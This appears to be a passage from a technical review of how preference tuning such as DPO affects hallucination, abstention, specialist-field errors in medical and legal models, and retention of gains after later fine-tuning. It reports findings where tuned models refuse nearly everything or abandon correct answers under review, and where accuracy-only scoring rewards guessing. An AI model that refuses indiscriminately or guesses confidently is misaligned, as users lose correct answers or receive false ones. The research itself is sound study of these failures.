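*The Alignment Paradox* proposes a limit on how much margin the loss can reward:

L = − log σ(min(βm, C)), with C = M₀ exp(−γH / log V)

H is the entropy of the reference model's first-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, and V is the vocabulary size. In the main setting, M₀ is 3.8 and γ is 1, so the cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and lower when it is not. Once the scaled margin βm reaches the cap, the pair has no further effect. An ordinary DPO pair has already lost about 96% of its initial weight when βm reaches 3.8. The cap therefore removes only small updates, which matter mainly if training repeats them many times.

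The results for Mistral-7B fit this.

| Epochs | Confident errors: DPO | Confident errors: capped | Reduction | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, though the paper sometimes calls it the base model. Its instruction tuning explains why it made 1,615 confident errors, compared with 97 or 63 for the real base model.

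Most of the headline reduction comes from the cap limiting the harm from overtraining. Developers often run DPO for a single epoch, and at that point the cap avoided only 39 errors. Stopping ordinary DPO after one epoch instead of eight would have avoided 779 errors, nearly as many as the 850 that the cap avoided at epoch 8. The one-epoch benefit was somewhat larger for models that had only been through SFT, with 5% fewer errors for Mistral-7B and 11% fewer for a Llama model, though the Llama model's errors fell only from 102 to 91. On Qwen3-8B, the capped version made about 3% more confident errors than ordinary DPO. The cap also didn't fully protect calibration. The capped Mistral-7B's ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 between the first and tenth epochs.

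Other researchers have tried different repairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) introduces a method that trains an ensemble of models and uses pessimistic estimates. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models again after preference tuning, including the DPO version of Tülu 3.

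### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated base model must make mistakes on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. To avoid these errors, the model has to decline to answer.

Preference pairs can teach this directly. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a recipe that starts by sorting questions into those the model can answer and those it can't. After SFT on half of the questions, the model answers the other half, and those answers supply the pairs:

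- If the model knows the answer, its correct answer is the chosen one and "I don't know" is rejected.
- If it doesn't, "I don't know" is the chosen one and its own wrong answer is rejected.

Without pairs of the first kind, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. In pairs of the second kind, the rejected answer is one the model actually gives, so lowering its probability should carry relatively little risk of the squeezing effect.

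Later work applies the same idea elsewhere. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses preference tuning to favor an honest refusal when a required tool is missing and correct use of the tool when it is available. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference tuning to reduce the excessive refusals that SFT on refusals often causes. A model can also learn to abstain indirectly. According to the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), LACIE trains a model on pairs from a speaker-listener game to improve its calibration, and the model also begins to abstain.

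A fair test of abstention has to count the correct answers lost as well as the errors avoided. *The Alignment Paradox* measured both for a simple prompt that told tuned models to answer "I do not know" if they weren't completely confident. The test set had equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers.

| Model | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 2.8% |
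| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8% | 34.8% |

The smallest gains mean little, because a control run without the instruction also "avoided" 0.5% to 3.7% of the errors. Qwen3-8B abstained far more often, but in ordinary use confident correct answers are more common than confident errors. If there were more than about two correct answers for every error, the prompt would lose more correct answers than it avoided errors. Asking Tülu 3 to review its own answer was worse still. This avoided 99.5% of the errors but lost 98.1% of the correct answers, so the model had learned to back down whether or not its answer was right.

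Better calibration could let a model avoid errors by abstaining while losing fewer correct answers. The researchers tuned an abstention rule to keep at least 97% of correct answers, then subtracted the number of correct answers lost from the number of errors avoided. The difference was 21 before DPO, 8 after ordinary DPO and 54 after DPO with the cap.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

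The same rule can apply to preference data. If a developer builds pairs from right-or-wrong grades, "I don't know" loses to a correct answer and ties with a wrong one. Ties produce no pair, so "I don't know" can appear only as the rejected answer.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores zero, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Guessing then pays only if

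p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong dose in a hospital does more harm than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how the usual scoring by accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced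 errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

These comparisons show what the scores reward, but they don't test whether a model trained under different scores would hallucinate less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving partial reward for "I don't know" during RLVR. The size of the reward controlled the balance between wrong answers and lost accuracy. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

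## Why does preference tuning miss the errors of a specialist field?

Preference tuning often misses the errors of a specialist field because its training pairs don't isolate them. A radiology report that puts a tumour in the wrong lung may differ from a correct one by a single word, but the two answers in an ordinary pair also differ in length, phrasing and detail. In tests on medical images, pairs that differ only in the decisive word have worked better. Such pairs can't fully make up for a model that interprets images poorly or a judge without expertise in the field. Most of the evidence comes from medical models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with less from law and programming.

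### Nine methods on two medical models

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine versions of DPO on LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each that had already been trained on medical images and text. The researchers drew 10,000 examples from each model's own training data and used them to build the preference pairs and to do a matching SFT run. The SFT run let them tell whether an improvement came from the preference pairs or from more training on medical examples.

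The nine versions differ mainly in how they make the rejected side of a pair. Some use a reference answer to which GPT-4o has added errors, or an answer the model gave from an image covered in random noise. Others keep the answer and corrupt the image. IRPO samples 20 of the model's own answers and pairs the one closest in wording to the reference answer with the one furthest from it. MMedPO, the only version designed for medicine, combines GPT-4o's errors with noise over the clinically important part of the image.

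The models answered questions about radiology and pathology images, described 164 images from a question bank for medical exams, and wrote reports on 1,031 chest X-rays. For the descriptions and reports, GPT-4o split each reference text into statements and compared them with the model's output. Completeness is roughly the share of statements that the output conveys, and contradiction is the share that it contradicts. The table shows some results for LLaVA-Med, in percent.

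| LLaVA-Med | Question accuracy | Captions: completeness | Captions: contradiction | Reports: completeness | Reports: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| DPO, errors by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| The same with an SFT term | 42.0 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| IRPO | 39.0 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
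| MMedPO | 40.1 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 12.7 |

All nine versions of DPO improved question accuracy, but most of the gain came from SFT. On LLaVA-Med, the best version reached 42.0%, one point above SFT. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 51.9% with SFT and to 53.2% with the best version of DPO. Only DPO with GPT-4o's errors beat SFT on both models. When LLaVA-Med was trained for five epochs instead of three, SFT kept its gain, but none of the nine versions still beat the original model.

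No method was consistently best on captions and reports. DPO with GPT-4o's errors made LLaVA-Med's captions more complete but its X-ray reports less complete. IRPO improved reports the most but left captions almost unchanged. HuatuoGPT-Vision's completeness scores changed by at most about two points. Kim and colleagues note that many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

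A later comparison looks more favourable to DPO. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, applied four preference methods to two models that write chest X-ray reports. The methods improved almost every clinical score. However, both models had already had SFT on about 271,000 examples of the same task, and the comparison did not include a run with extra SFT. The results suggest that preference tuning can improve a specialist model, but they do not show whether it helps more than further SFT would.

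### What the expert reviewers found

Two reviewers, a rehabilitation physician and a medical student, compared LLaVA-Med's outputs with the reference texts for 40 captions and 40 X-ray reports. They called a misreading of the image severe if it could undermine the diagnosis, and minor if it left the clinical meaning largely intact. The last column counts vague anatomical references in the reports.

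| LLaVA-Med | Captions: severe | Captions: minor | Reports: severe | Reports: minor | Reports: vague references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15% | 9 |
| SFT | 85% | 15% | 77.5% | 17.5% | 24 |
| DPO, errors by GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 57.5% | 35% | 22 |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60% | 35% | 14 |

DPO with GPT-4o's errors cut severe misreadings in captions from 82.5% to 50%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30%, which is partly progress, because a severe error that becomes milder counts as minor. But only 8 of the 40 captions were free of misreadings, up from 4.

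The reviewers also sorted the mistakes into four types:

- Modality misidentification means getting the kind of image wrong, such as taking a pathology slide for an ordinary photograph.
- Spatial or laterality confusion means getting the position or side wrong, such as describing a problem in the left lung as being in the right.
- Anatomical misidentification means naming the wrong body part, such as an arm instead of a leg.
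- Lack of anatomical specificity means being too vague, such as writing "right lung" where the reference has "right lower lobe".

In captions, DPO reduced wrong modalities from 11 to 5 but increased wrong body parts from 6 to 11. In reports, vague references rose from 9 to 22 with DPO. The preference loss is probably not the cause, since they also rose with SFT, to 24. Both methods trained the model towards the same reference answers, which may have taught it to describe anatomy in more general terms.

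### Pairs that change one attribute

Kim and colleagues then built pairs around these four types of error. They used lists of keywords, such as "CT", "lung" and "right", to find which errors each example could illustrate. GPT-4o replaced one keyword in the answer with a plausible but wrong alternative, such as "left" for "right", and changed nothing else. To make image pairs, they looked for a second image that differed in the same attribute, such as a similar scan with the problem on the other side. The new training set also had 10,000 examples.

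The table shows accuracy on all questions and on the questions relevant to each type of error. "Best standard DPO" is the highest accuracy any of the nine standard versions achieved on each set of questions.

| LLaVA-Med, accuracy (%) | Before | SFT | Best standard DPO | Targeted image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 38.7 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Modality | 49.8 | 56.2 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
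| Position or side | 26.6 | 30.2 | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Body part | 40.3 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Anatomical detail | 10.0 | 14.2 | 14.9 | 20.8 |

The targeted pairs beat the best standard version by 3.6 points overall and scored higher on every set. Pairs that changed only the text reached 45.5%, almost the same as pairs that changed only the image, and combining the two gave no further gain.

The same keyword rules built the training pairs and sorted the test questions, so the results by error type partly reflect training on those keywords. The overall score doesn't depend on that sorting, but about three quarters of all the questions matched the body-part keywords. No SFT run used the new examples. Examples chosen by keyword may suit this test better than a random sample would.

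The gain was also shown only for question answering. Kim and colleagues don't report results for the targeted model on captions or X-ray reports, where the reviewers had found the errors. The training swaps one word in an answer, which is close to what a short question tests, so the benefit may be smaller in a long report. Even after this training, the model answered only 36% of the questions about position or side correctly.

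### Missing knowledge or perception

The errors may occur because the model can't detect the relevant details in the image. If it can't tell from an X-ray which lung is affected, training it to prefer "left" or "right" won't help with a new patient. The high rate of severe misreadings supports this explanation, and Kim and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-Med can't interpret medical images accurately enough.

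But LLaVA-Med also seems to have used its existing abilities poorly. The targeted pairs came from its own training data and still raised its accuracy by 6.9 points. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They froze the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and trained only the language model. Their method, FIRE-MPO, raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's average score over three medical tests from 61.2 to 69.7.

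The frozen encoder was probably already supplying useful details that the language model did not use. Some of the gain may instead come from learning the wording of the tests' answers, because the training examples came from the same three collections as the test questions. Perception therefore limits what preference tuning can achieve, but the models in these studies had not reached that limit.

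Developers can supply missing knowledge in other ways. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) improves the retrieval of legal texts and uses DPO to teach the model to answer when the retrieved text is sufficient and abstain when it isn't. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) first continues pretraining on text about the new material and then uses preference pairs to help the model draw on it. In this second step, training at the original DPO paper's learning rate made accuracy fall sharply late in the run with all four losses tested, including IPO and KTO.

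### Rejected answers without the right errors

If both reports in a pair name the correct lung, the model can't learn from that pair to tell left from right. A report written from a noisy image may be wrong in many ways, but it won't necessarily confuse the two sides.

The closest comparison in the medical benchmark supports this explanation. GPT-4o wrote the errors for both one of the standard versions and the targeted text pairs. Accuracy reached 41.3% when GPT-4o could add errors freely and 45.5% when it had to change a particular attribute. The underlying examples also differed, so the choice of error may not explain the whole gap. The earlier work on references to invented prior examinations also fits, since DPO removed most of these references when the rejected reports were full of them.

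Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness*, raise the same concern about questions on image quality, such as blur, noise and lighting. They point out that the rejected answers in earlier work may not cover the many forms of hallucination. Their method hides parts of a correct answer and has a model fill the gaps without seeing the image. The resulting errors reflect what the model would guess from language alone, and are probably closer to its real mistakes than random corruption would be.

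Deliberately inserted errors can also be less serious than intended. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating radiology reports, the researchers inserted errors they intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists reviewed the reports and judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, because an added finding is often harmless. If a developer used such errors as rejected answers, much of the training would teach the model to avoid mistakes that matter little to doctors.

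Inserted errors can also fail by being too obvious, as an experiment on Ukrainian law shows. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, created 2,244 pairs of legal texts that were identical except for one corrupted citation. Qwen2.5-3B learned to favour the correct text in 99.7% of the validation pairs, and had passed 95% after 30 training steps.

The task was easy because the corruptions were simple to spot. In about a quarter of the pairs, the false article number lay between 9000 and 9999, far beyond the end of any Ukrainian legal code. In about half, the citation pointed to an unrelated code. Ovcharov says the result doesn't show that the model learned which law applies to a dispute, and the experiment didn't test citations in text the model writes itself.

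Harder pairs would use neighbouring articles, or provisions that had been repealed by the date of the case. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, lists other errors that a model can't spot from how the number looks, such as citing the right article but the wrong paragraph.

### A signal spread over irrelevant words

A preference pair can include a specialist error and still do little to correct it, because DPO's margin adds up the changes in log-probability over every token in both answers. Suppose two 100-token reports use different wording throughout, and only one word in each decides whether the report is correct. Training can reach a margin of 18 by raising the log-probability of each token in the preferred report by 0.09 and lowering that of each token in the rejected report by the same amount, which hardly changes the probability of the decisive words.

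Suppose the two reports in a preference pair are identical except that one has "right" and the other "left". The terms for the words before that point are the same in both reports and cancel, leaving only the choice between "right" and "left" and any effect of that choice on the probability of the words after it. Ordinary DPO then acts mostly on the word that differs, which may be why Kim and colleagues' targeted pairs worked without a new loss function.

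Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared three tuned versions of a model to see which had most raised the probability of the medical words in correct X-ray reports. Ordinary DPO came first in 14% of reports, MMedPO in 27% and FIRE-MPO in 59%. If the methods were equal, each would come first in about a third. On non-medical words they were almost level, at 36%, 33% and 30%. These percentages count first places, so they don't mean that only 14% of DPO's training signal goes to medical words. FIRE-MPO's lead is unsurprising, since it trains only on the words that differ clinically.

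They also found that differences in style can undermine preference tuning. Medical developers often use the reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured, so the model can tell the two apart without any medical knowledge. In the experiment, the model got better at favouring the chosen answers and copied their length, but its medical accuracy didn't improve. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues used the original reference reports instead of versions rewritten in the model's own style, word-overlap scores rose slightly while clinical scores fell.

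FIRE-MPO changes both the preference pairs and the loss. It builds pairs by editing only the clinically wrong words in the model's own answers, or by inserting an error if the answer was right. The loss counts only the edited words, and a penalty keeps the rest of the output close to the reference model. To measure the effect of each change separately, the researchers trained HuatuoGPT-Vision with each combination of pairs and loss and tested it on SLAKE, a set of about 1,000 questions on medical images.

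| SLAKE accuracy (%) | Ordinary DPO loss | FIRE-MPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers in the short reference style | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Edited versions of the model's own answers | 64.3 | 68.1 |

Changing only the loss added 1.8 points and changing only the pairs added 2.3, but both gains are small enough to be chance. Changing both added 6.1, which probably isn't chance. So the diluted signal seems to be part of the problem, and the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

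Narrowing the loss also has risks, because when the reward depends on only a few words, little else keeps the rest of the output stable. In the same study, Mask-DPO, which trains on selected sentences, scored 3.4 points higher than ordinary DPO on one model and 2.9 points lower on the other. Without its penalty, FIRE-MPO's score on X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

The problem is familiar in programming, where one wrong character can break an otherwise correct program. *Focused-DPO* (2025) argues that ordinary preference tuning doesn't target the error-prone parts of a program, and concentrates training on them. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) takes its preference pairs from debugging, with the corrected program as the chosen answer and the version before the fix as the rejected one. A mask directs the penalty at the tokens responsible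 for the fault. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) applies a similar idea to security flaws, after an SFT stage in which the model learns to describe the possible flaw before writing the code.

### Judges that cannot see the error

Automatic labelling works only if the judge can recognise the field's errors. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, show how quickly a detector can lose this ability. They trained one on HaluEval, a general collection of faithful answers and ChatGPT-written hallucinations. On new examples from that collection, the detector scored a random hallucinated answer higher than a random faithful one 97.7% of the time.

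On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence from research abstracts, the detector scored 51.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 34.9%, and its results match those of a detector that labels every claim as hallucinated. Preference pairs labelled by this detector would be close to random. A detector based on PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 80.8% after fine-tuning on 484 SciFact examples. The test had only 106 claims, so these figures are rough, but the gap between the two detectors is large.

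Chundru and Biswas also used HaluEval for DPO, training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 21,000 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers. According to their detector, the model's hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. The detector was trained on the same collection, so its scores may partly reflect how closely answers resemble HaluEval's. On short questions, it worked almost as well when they removed the source text, which suggests that it could often recognise ChatGPT's errors without checking facts. They did not try DPO on the biomedical claims, so the study shows that a general detector can fail in a new field, but not how much this harms preference tuning.

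The X-ray experiments by Hu and colleagues come closer to showing that harm. GPT-4o rewrote each of the model's reports to match the facts in the reference report. Training on the resulting pairs raised the model's score for identifying chest abnormalities from 0.627 to 0.645 when GPT-4o had help from a program that compares the medical findings in the two texts. Without that program, training lowered the score to 0.615. A general model's corrections alone were apparently not reliable enough to learn from.

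Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used a medical checker to build preference pairs for models that summarize hospital notes for patients. The checker, MedCAT, flagged medical concepts that appeared in a summary but had no support in the notes, and the model revised its text. For DPO, the revised summary was the chosen answer and the original was the rejected one. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary then counted the hallucinations.

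| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported statements | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT on summaries by clinicians | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision with MedCAT, no training | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on pairs from such revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

DPO roughly halved the total, while SFT nearly doubled it. Clinicians often draw on more than the notes when they write these summaries, so SFT probably taught the model to add details that the notes don't contain.

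DPO reduced only the unsupported statements, and the number of contradicted facts stayed at eight. The checker may miss some contradictions, because a summary can contradict the notes while using the same medical terms, for example by telling a patient to start a drug that the doctor had stopped. Still, revision with the same checker left only one contradiction, so the chosen answers probably did correct many of them. The model may have learned a general habit of leaving out anything the notes don't mention, which doesn't help when it misreads something they do mention. With counts this small, chance could also play a part.

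A judge can also flag errors that aren't there. Ovcharov tested a checker that looks up legal citations in a database of articles cited by Ukrainian courts. With a small database, it flagged 15% to 21% of the citations from four commercial models as false. With a database about 700 times larger, it flagged only 0.1% to 1.1% in the same answers. Ovcharov checked 54 of the citations flagged with the small database against a separate register of legislation, and all were real articles. If a developer used the small database to label preference pairs, DPO would teach the model to avoid valid laws that courts rarely cite. Even with the large database, the checker only tests whether an article exists, so it would miss a real article cited for a claim it doesn't support.

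### Topics far from the training data

Developers sometimes tune a model on one subject and hope it becomes more accurate on others. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with several preference methods and found that accuracy on other subjects rose only slightly or fell.

The researchers used about 2,700 pairs of biographies for each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each pair, the biography with the higher FActScore was the chosen answer. They then tested the models on new biographies, open-ended topics, short factual questions and questions with a false premise. One false-premise question asks why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, although he won the 1921 prize. The table gives FActScore for the first two tests and accuracy for the other two, all in percent.

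| Training | Biographies | Open-ended topics | False premises | Short facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2, DPO with claim-level pairs | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3, before | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3, DPO with claim-level pairs | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

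DPO made Llama 2 and Llama 3 more accurate on biographies and, to a lesser extent, on open-ended topics, but less accurate on short facts. Llama 2 improved by 13 points on false premises, while Llama 3 fell by 27.

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. Under-alignment means training hardly changes the model's behaviour outside the training topics. Over-alignment means the model changes in the wrong way, for example by picking up a vague style from the biographies. To tell them apart, they counted the tokens in the tuned model's answers that the original model would have ranked lower. Answers on open-ended topics had about a third as many of these tokens as biographies did, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

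This diagnosis fits the small gains on open-ended topics but can't explain the large losses. The count covered only Llama 2's answers on the biographies and the open-ended topics. Llama 3's 27-point drop on false premises means that training changed its answers a great deal, and for the worse, which looks more like over-alignment.

Their remedy, APEFT, adds preference pairs about single claims. ChatGPT splits the biographies into separate claims, and the model judges several times whether each one is true. The researchers keep the claims on which the model's judgements vary and pair a correct judgement with an incorrect one. They added 2,063 of these pairs to the biographies. Across both models and all the methods, the average score rose by 3.45%.

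For Llama 3, adding the claim-level pairs mostly recovered performance that preference tuning had lost. With DPO, the pairs raised its average over the four tests from 72.6 to 76.2, but the untuned model had scored 78.2. With three of the other four preference methods, adding the pairs brought the average above the untuned model's. Much of the gain came from questions with false premises, perhaps because learning to judge whether a claim is true helps a model spot a false one in a question. Models trained instead on pairs based on trivia questions usually did better on short facts and worse on false premises. The format of the training pairs therefore seems to affect which skills carry over.

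Other work found that accuracy transfers between domains more easily. Gu and colleagues reduced false claims in biographies by training on other questions. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on one of three domains, including biographies and medical questions, and found the models also became more factual in the other two. Data from the target domain still worked better.

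Distance from the training topics is a weak explanation for the failures in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, because all the training examples were medical. Their targeted pairs came from the same training data as the standard pairs and differed mainly in which errors they contained.

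## What happens to the gains when training continues after preference tuning?

Later training can undo some of the gains from preference tuning, but nobody appears to have measured how much of a reduction in hallucination remains afterward. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. SFT after DPO weakens the learned preferences, SFT on new facts makes models forget old ones, and reinforcement learning on mathematics has made models answer unanswerable questions. Much of this damage looks avoidable if the later stage includes examples or penalties that protect the earlier gains. Most of the controlled experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

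### Why a later stage can undo an earlier one

The SFT loss doesn't include rejected answers, so their probability can rise again without penalty. It also has no term for the reference model or for the preference-tuned model that SFT starts from, so it doesn't penalise drift from either. Since both stages adjust the same parameters, training on a new subject also changes the answers to old prompts.

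Suppose DPO has given a pair a margin of 18 at β = 0.1, so the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to 0.14. SFT on other material then lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and raises the rejected one's by 10, which reduces the margin to 3. SFT does nothing to restore the margin. If DPO were still running, the pair's weight would rise to 0.43, and training would push the margin back up about three times as hard as it did at 18.

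In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, with DPO on human preferences and then with SFT on general instructions. The DPO loss rose again during SFT. Even with five times as much DPO as SFT, the final model was biased towards the SFT objective.

They also prove that for some data, DPO followed by SFT never comes close to the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage runs. The proof treats the model as a single softmax layer with fixed inputs, and it doesn't show that ordinary data behave this way.

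Fernando and colleagues did not measure hallucination. A higher DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes more false statements, because a rejected answer can regain some probability and still be too unlikely to appear in the model's output.

### The closest test so far

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, come closest to measuring the effect on hallucination. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained with several rounds of SFT and DPO, and ran further SFT on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model became much worse at refusing unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise.

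The fine-tuned model's hidden vectors still seemed to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the two using the original model's hidden vectors, and it still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining. Much of the lost behaviour returned after only 60 training steps on examples that answer "I don't know".

The table compares several ways to restore it, with results averaged over five sets of questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The last two columns show results after SFT on medical exam questions instead of HotpotQA.

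| Remedy | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy | Medical: F1 | Medical: refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the SFT | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2% | 64.2 | 8.1 |
| SFT on such examples afterwards | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% | 67.0 | 23.7 |
| The same, then DPO | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.0% | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| ORPO afterwards | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.6% | 70.1 | 44.0 |
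| Restoring selected weights | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% | 73.0 | 46.2 |

F1 alone is misleading here because a model that refuses everything gets about 67 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model with mixed-in examples scored almost exactly 67 on three of the five sets and had a tiny refusal gap, so it had probably learned to refuse nearly everything that looked like a test of honesty. DPO raised the medical model's F1 but narrowed its refusal gap, so some of the extra refusals were unjustified.

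The last method restores some neurons to the values they had before the new SFT. It picks those that matter most for honest refusals and least for the new task, then adjusts them to fit the rest of the network. It changed 20% of the parameters and took about 4 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for DPO.

The experiment can't show how much of DPO's contribution was lost, because the original model's behaviour came from SFT and DPO together. It also counts refusals, and a model that refuses when it should can still make false claims in long answers.

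A direct test would need four versions of one model: the starting model, the same model after DPO on factual pairs, after SFT on a new field, and after DPO followed by that SFT. If h is the hallucination rate of each version, the share of DPO's gain that survives is

(h_SFT − h_DPO+SFT) / (h_start − h_DPO)

Suppose DPO lowers the hallucination rate from 30% to 20%, and later SFT raises it back to 30%. If the same SFT without DPO would have produced a rate of 34%, then 4 points of DPO's 10-point gain have survived. A test of how much gain survives should therefore run the same SFT with and without DPO. It should count correct claims, false claims, refusals and loops separately. It should also use one SFT set of facts the model already knows and another of new facts, because the two can have very different effects.

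### Adapting a model to a new field

Developers can adapt a model to a field before or after preference tuning. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows how far preferences learned in one field carry over to another. Its experiments always ran the adaptation SFT before preference tuning, so they don't show whether preference gains survive later SFT. They also didn't measure hallucination.

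The researchers started from pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, GRPO and PPO, an older online method, on three changes of field. In one, the preference data covered summaries of Reddit posts and the target field was news articles. They also tried pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model writes the chosen answers for the target field and the dataset's original answers become the rejected ones. GPT-5-nano judged each model's summaries against human-written ones.

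| Llama-3.1-8B: SFT data | Preference tuning | Win rate: Reddit | Win rate: news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | None | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Reddit | DPO, Reddit pairs | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reddit | GRPO, Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| News | DPO, Reddit pairs | 67.8% | 56.8% |
| News, then Reddit | DPO, Reddit pairs | 91.9% | 65.6% |
| Teacher's news summaries | None | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Teacher's news summaries | DPO, teacher's news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |

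DPO on Reddit preference pairs also improved results on news, but by less than on Reddit. Training on the teacher's summaries helped far more than any choice of preference method, and adding DPO after that training slightly lowered the result on news.

The summaries also became less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries per article and measured how much they differed in meaning. This score fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit to 0.24 after DPO. Pseudo-labelling with offline methods, which train on fixed data, lowered it to below 0.1, while pseudo-labelling with GRPO and PPO kept it at 0.25 and 0.22. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed one template, opening with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human ones, and the judge didn't penalise this.

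Pseudo-labelling also reduced contradictions between summaries of the same article, which the paper links to more consistent use of facts. But 16 summaries can all repeat the same error. In the pairs, a stronger model wrote the chosen answers and the rejected ones came from elsewhere, a difference that made models less truthful in the biography experiments. The higher win rates are therefore poor evidence of greater accuracy.

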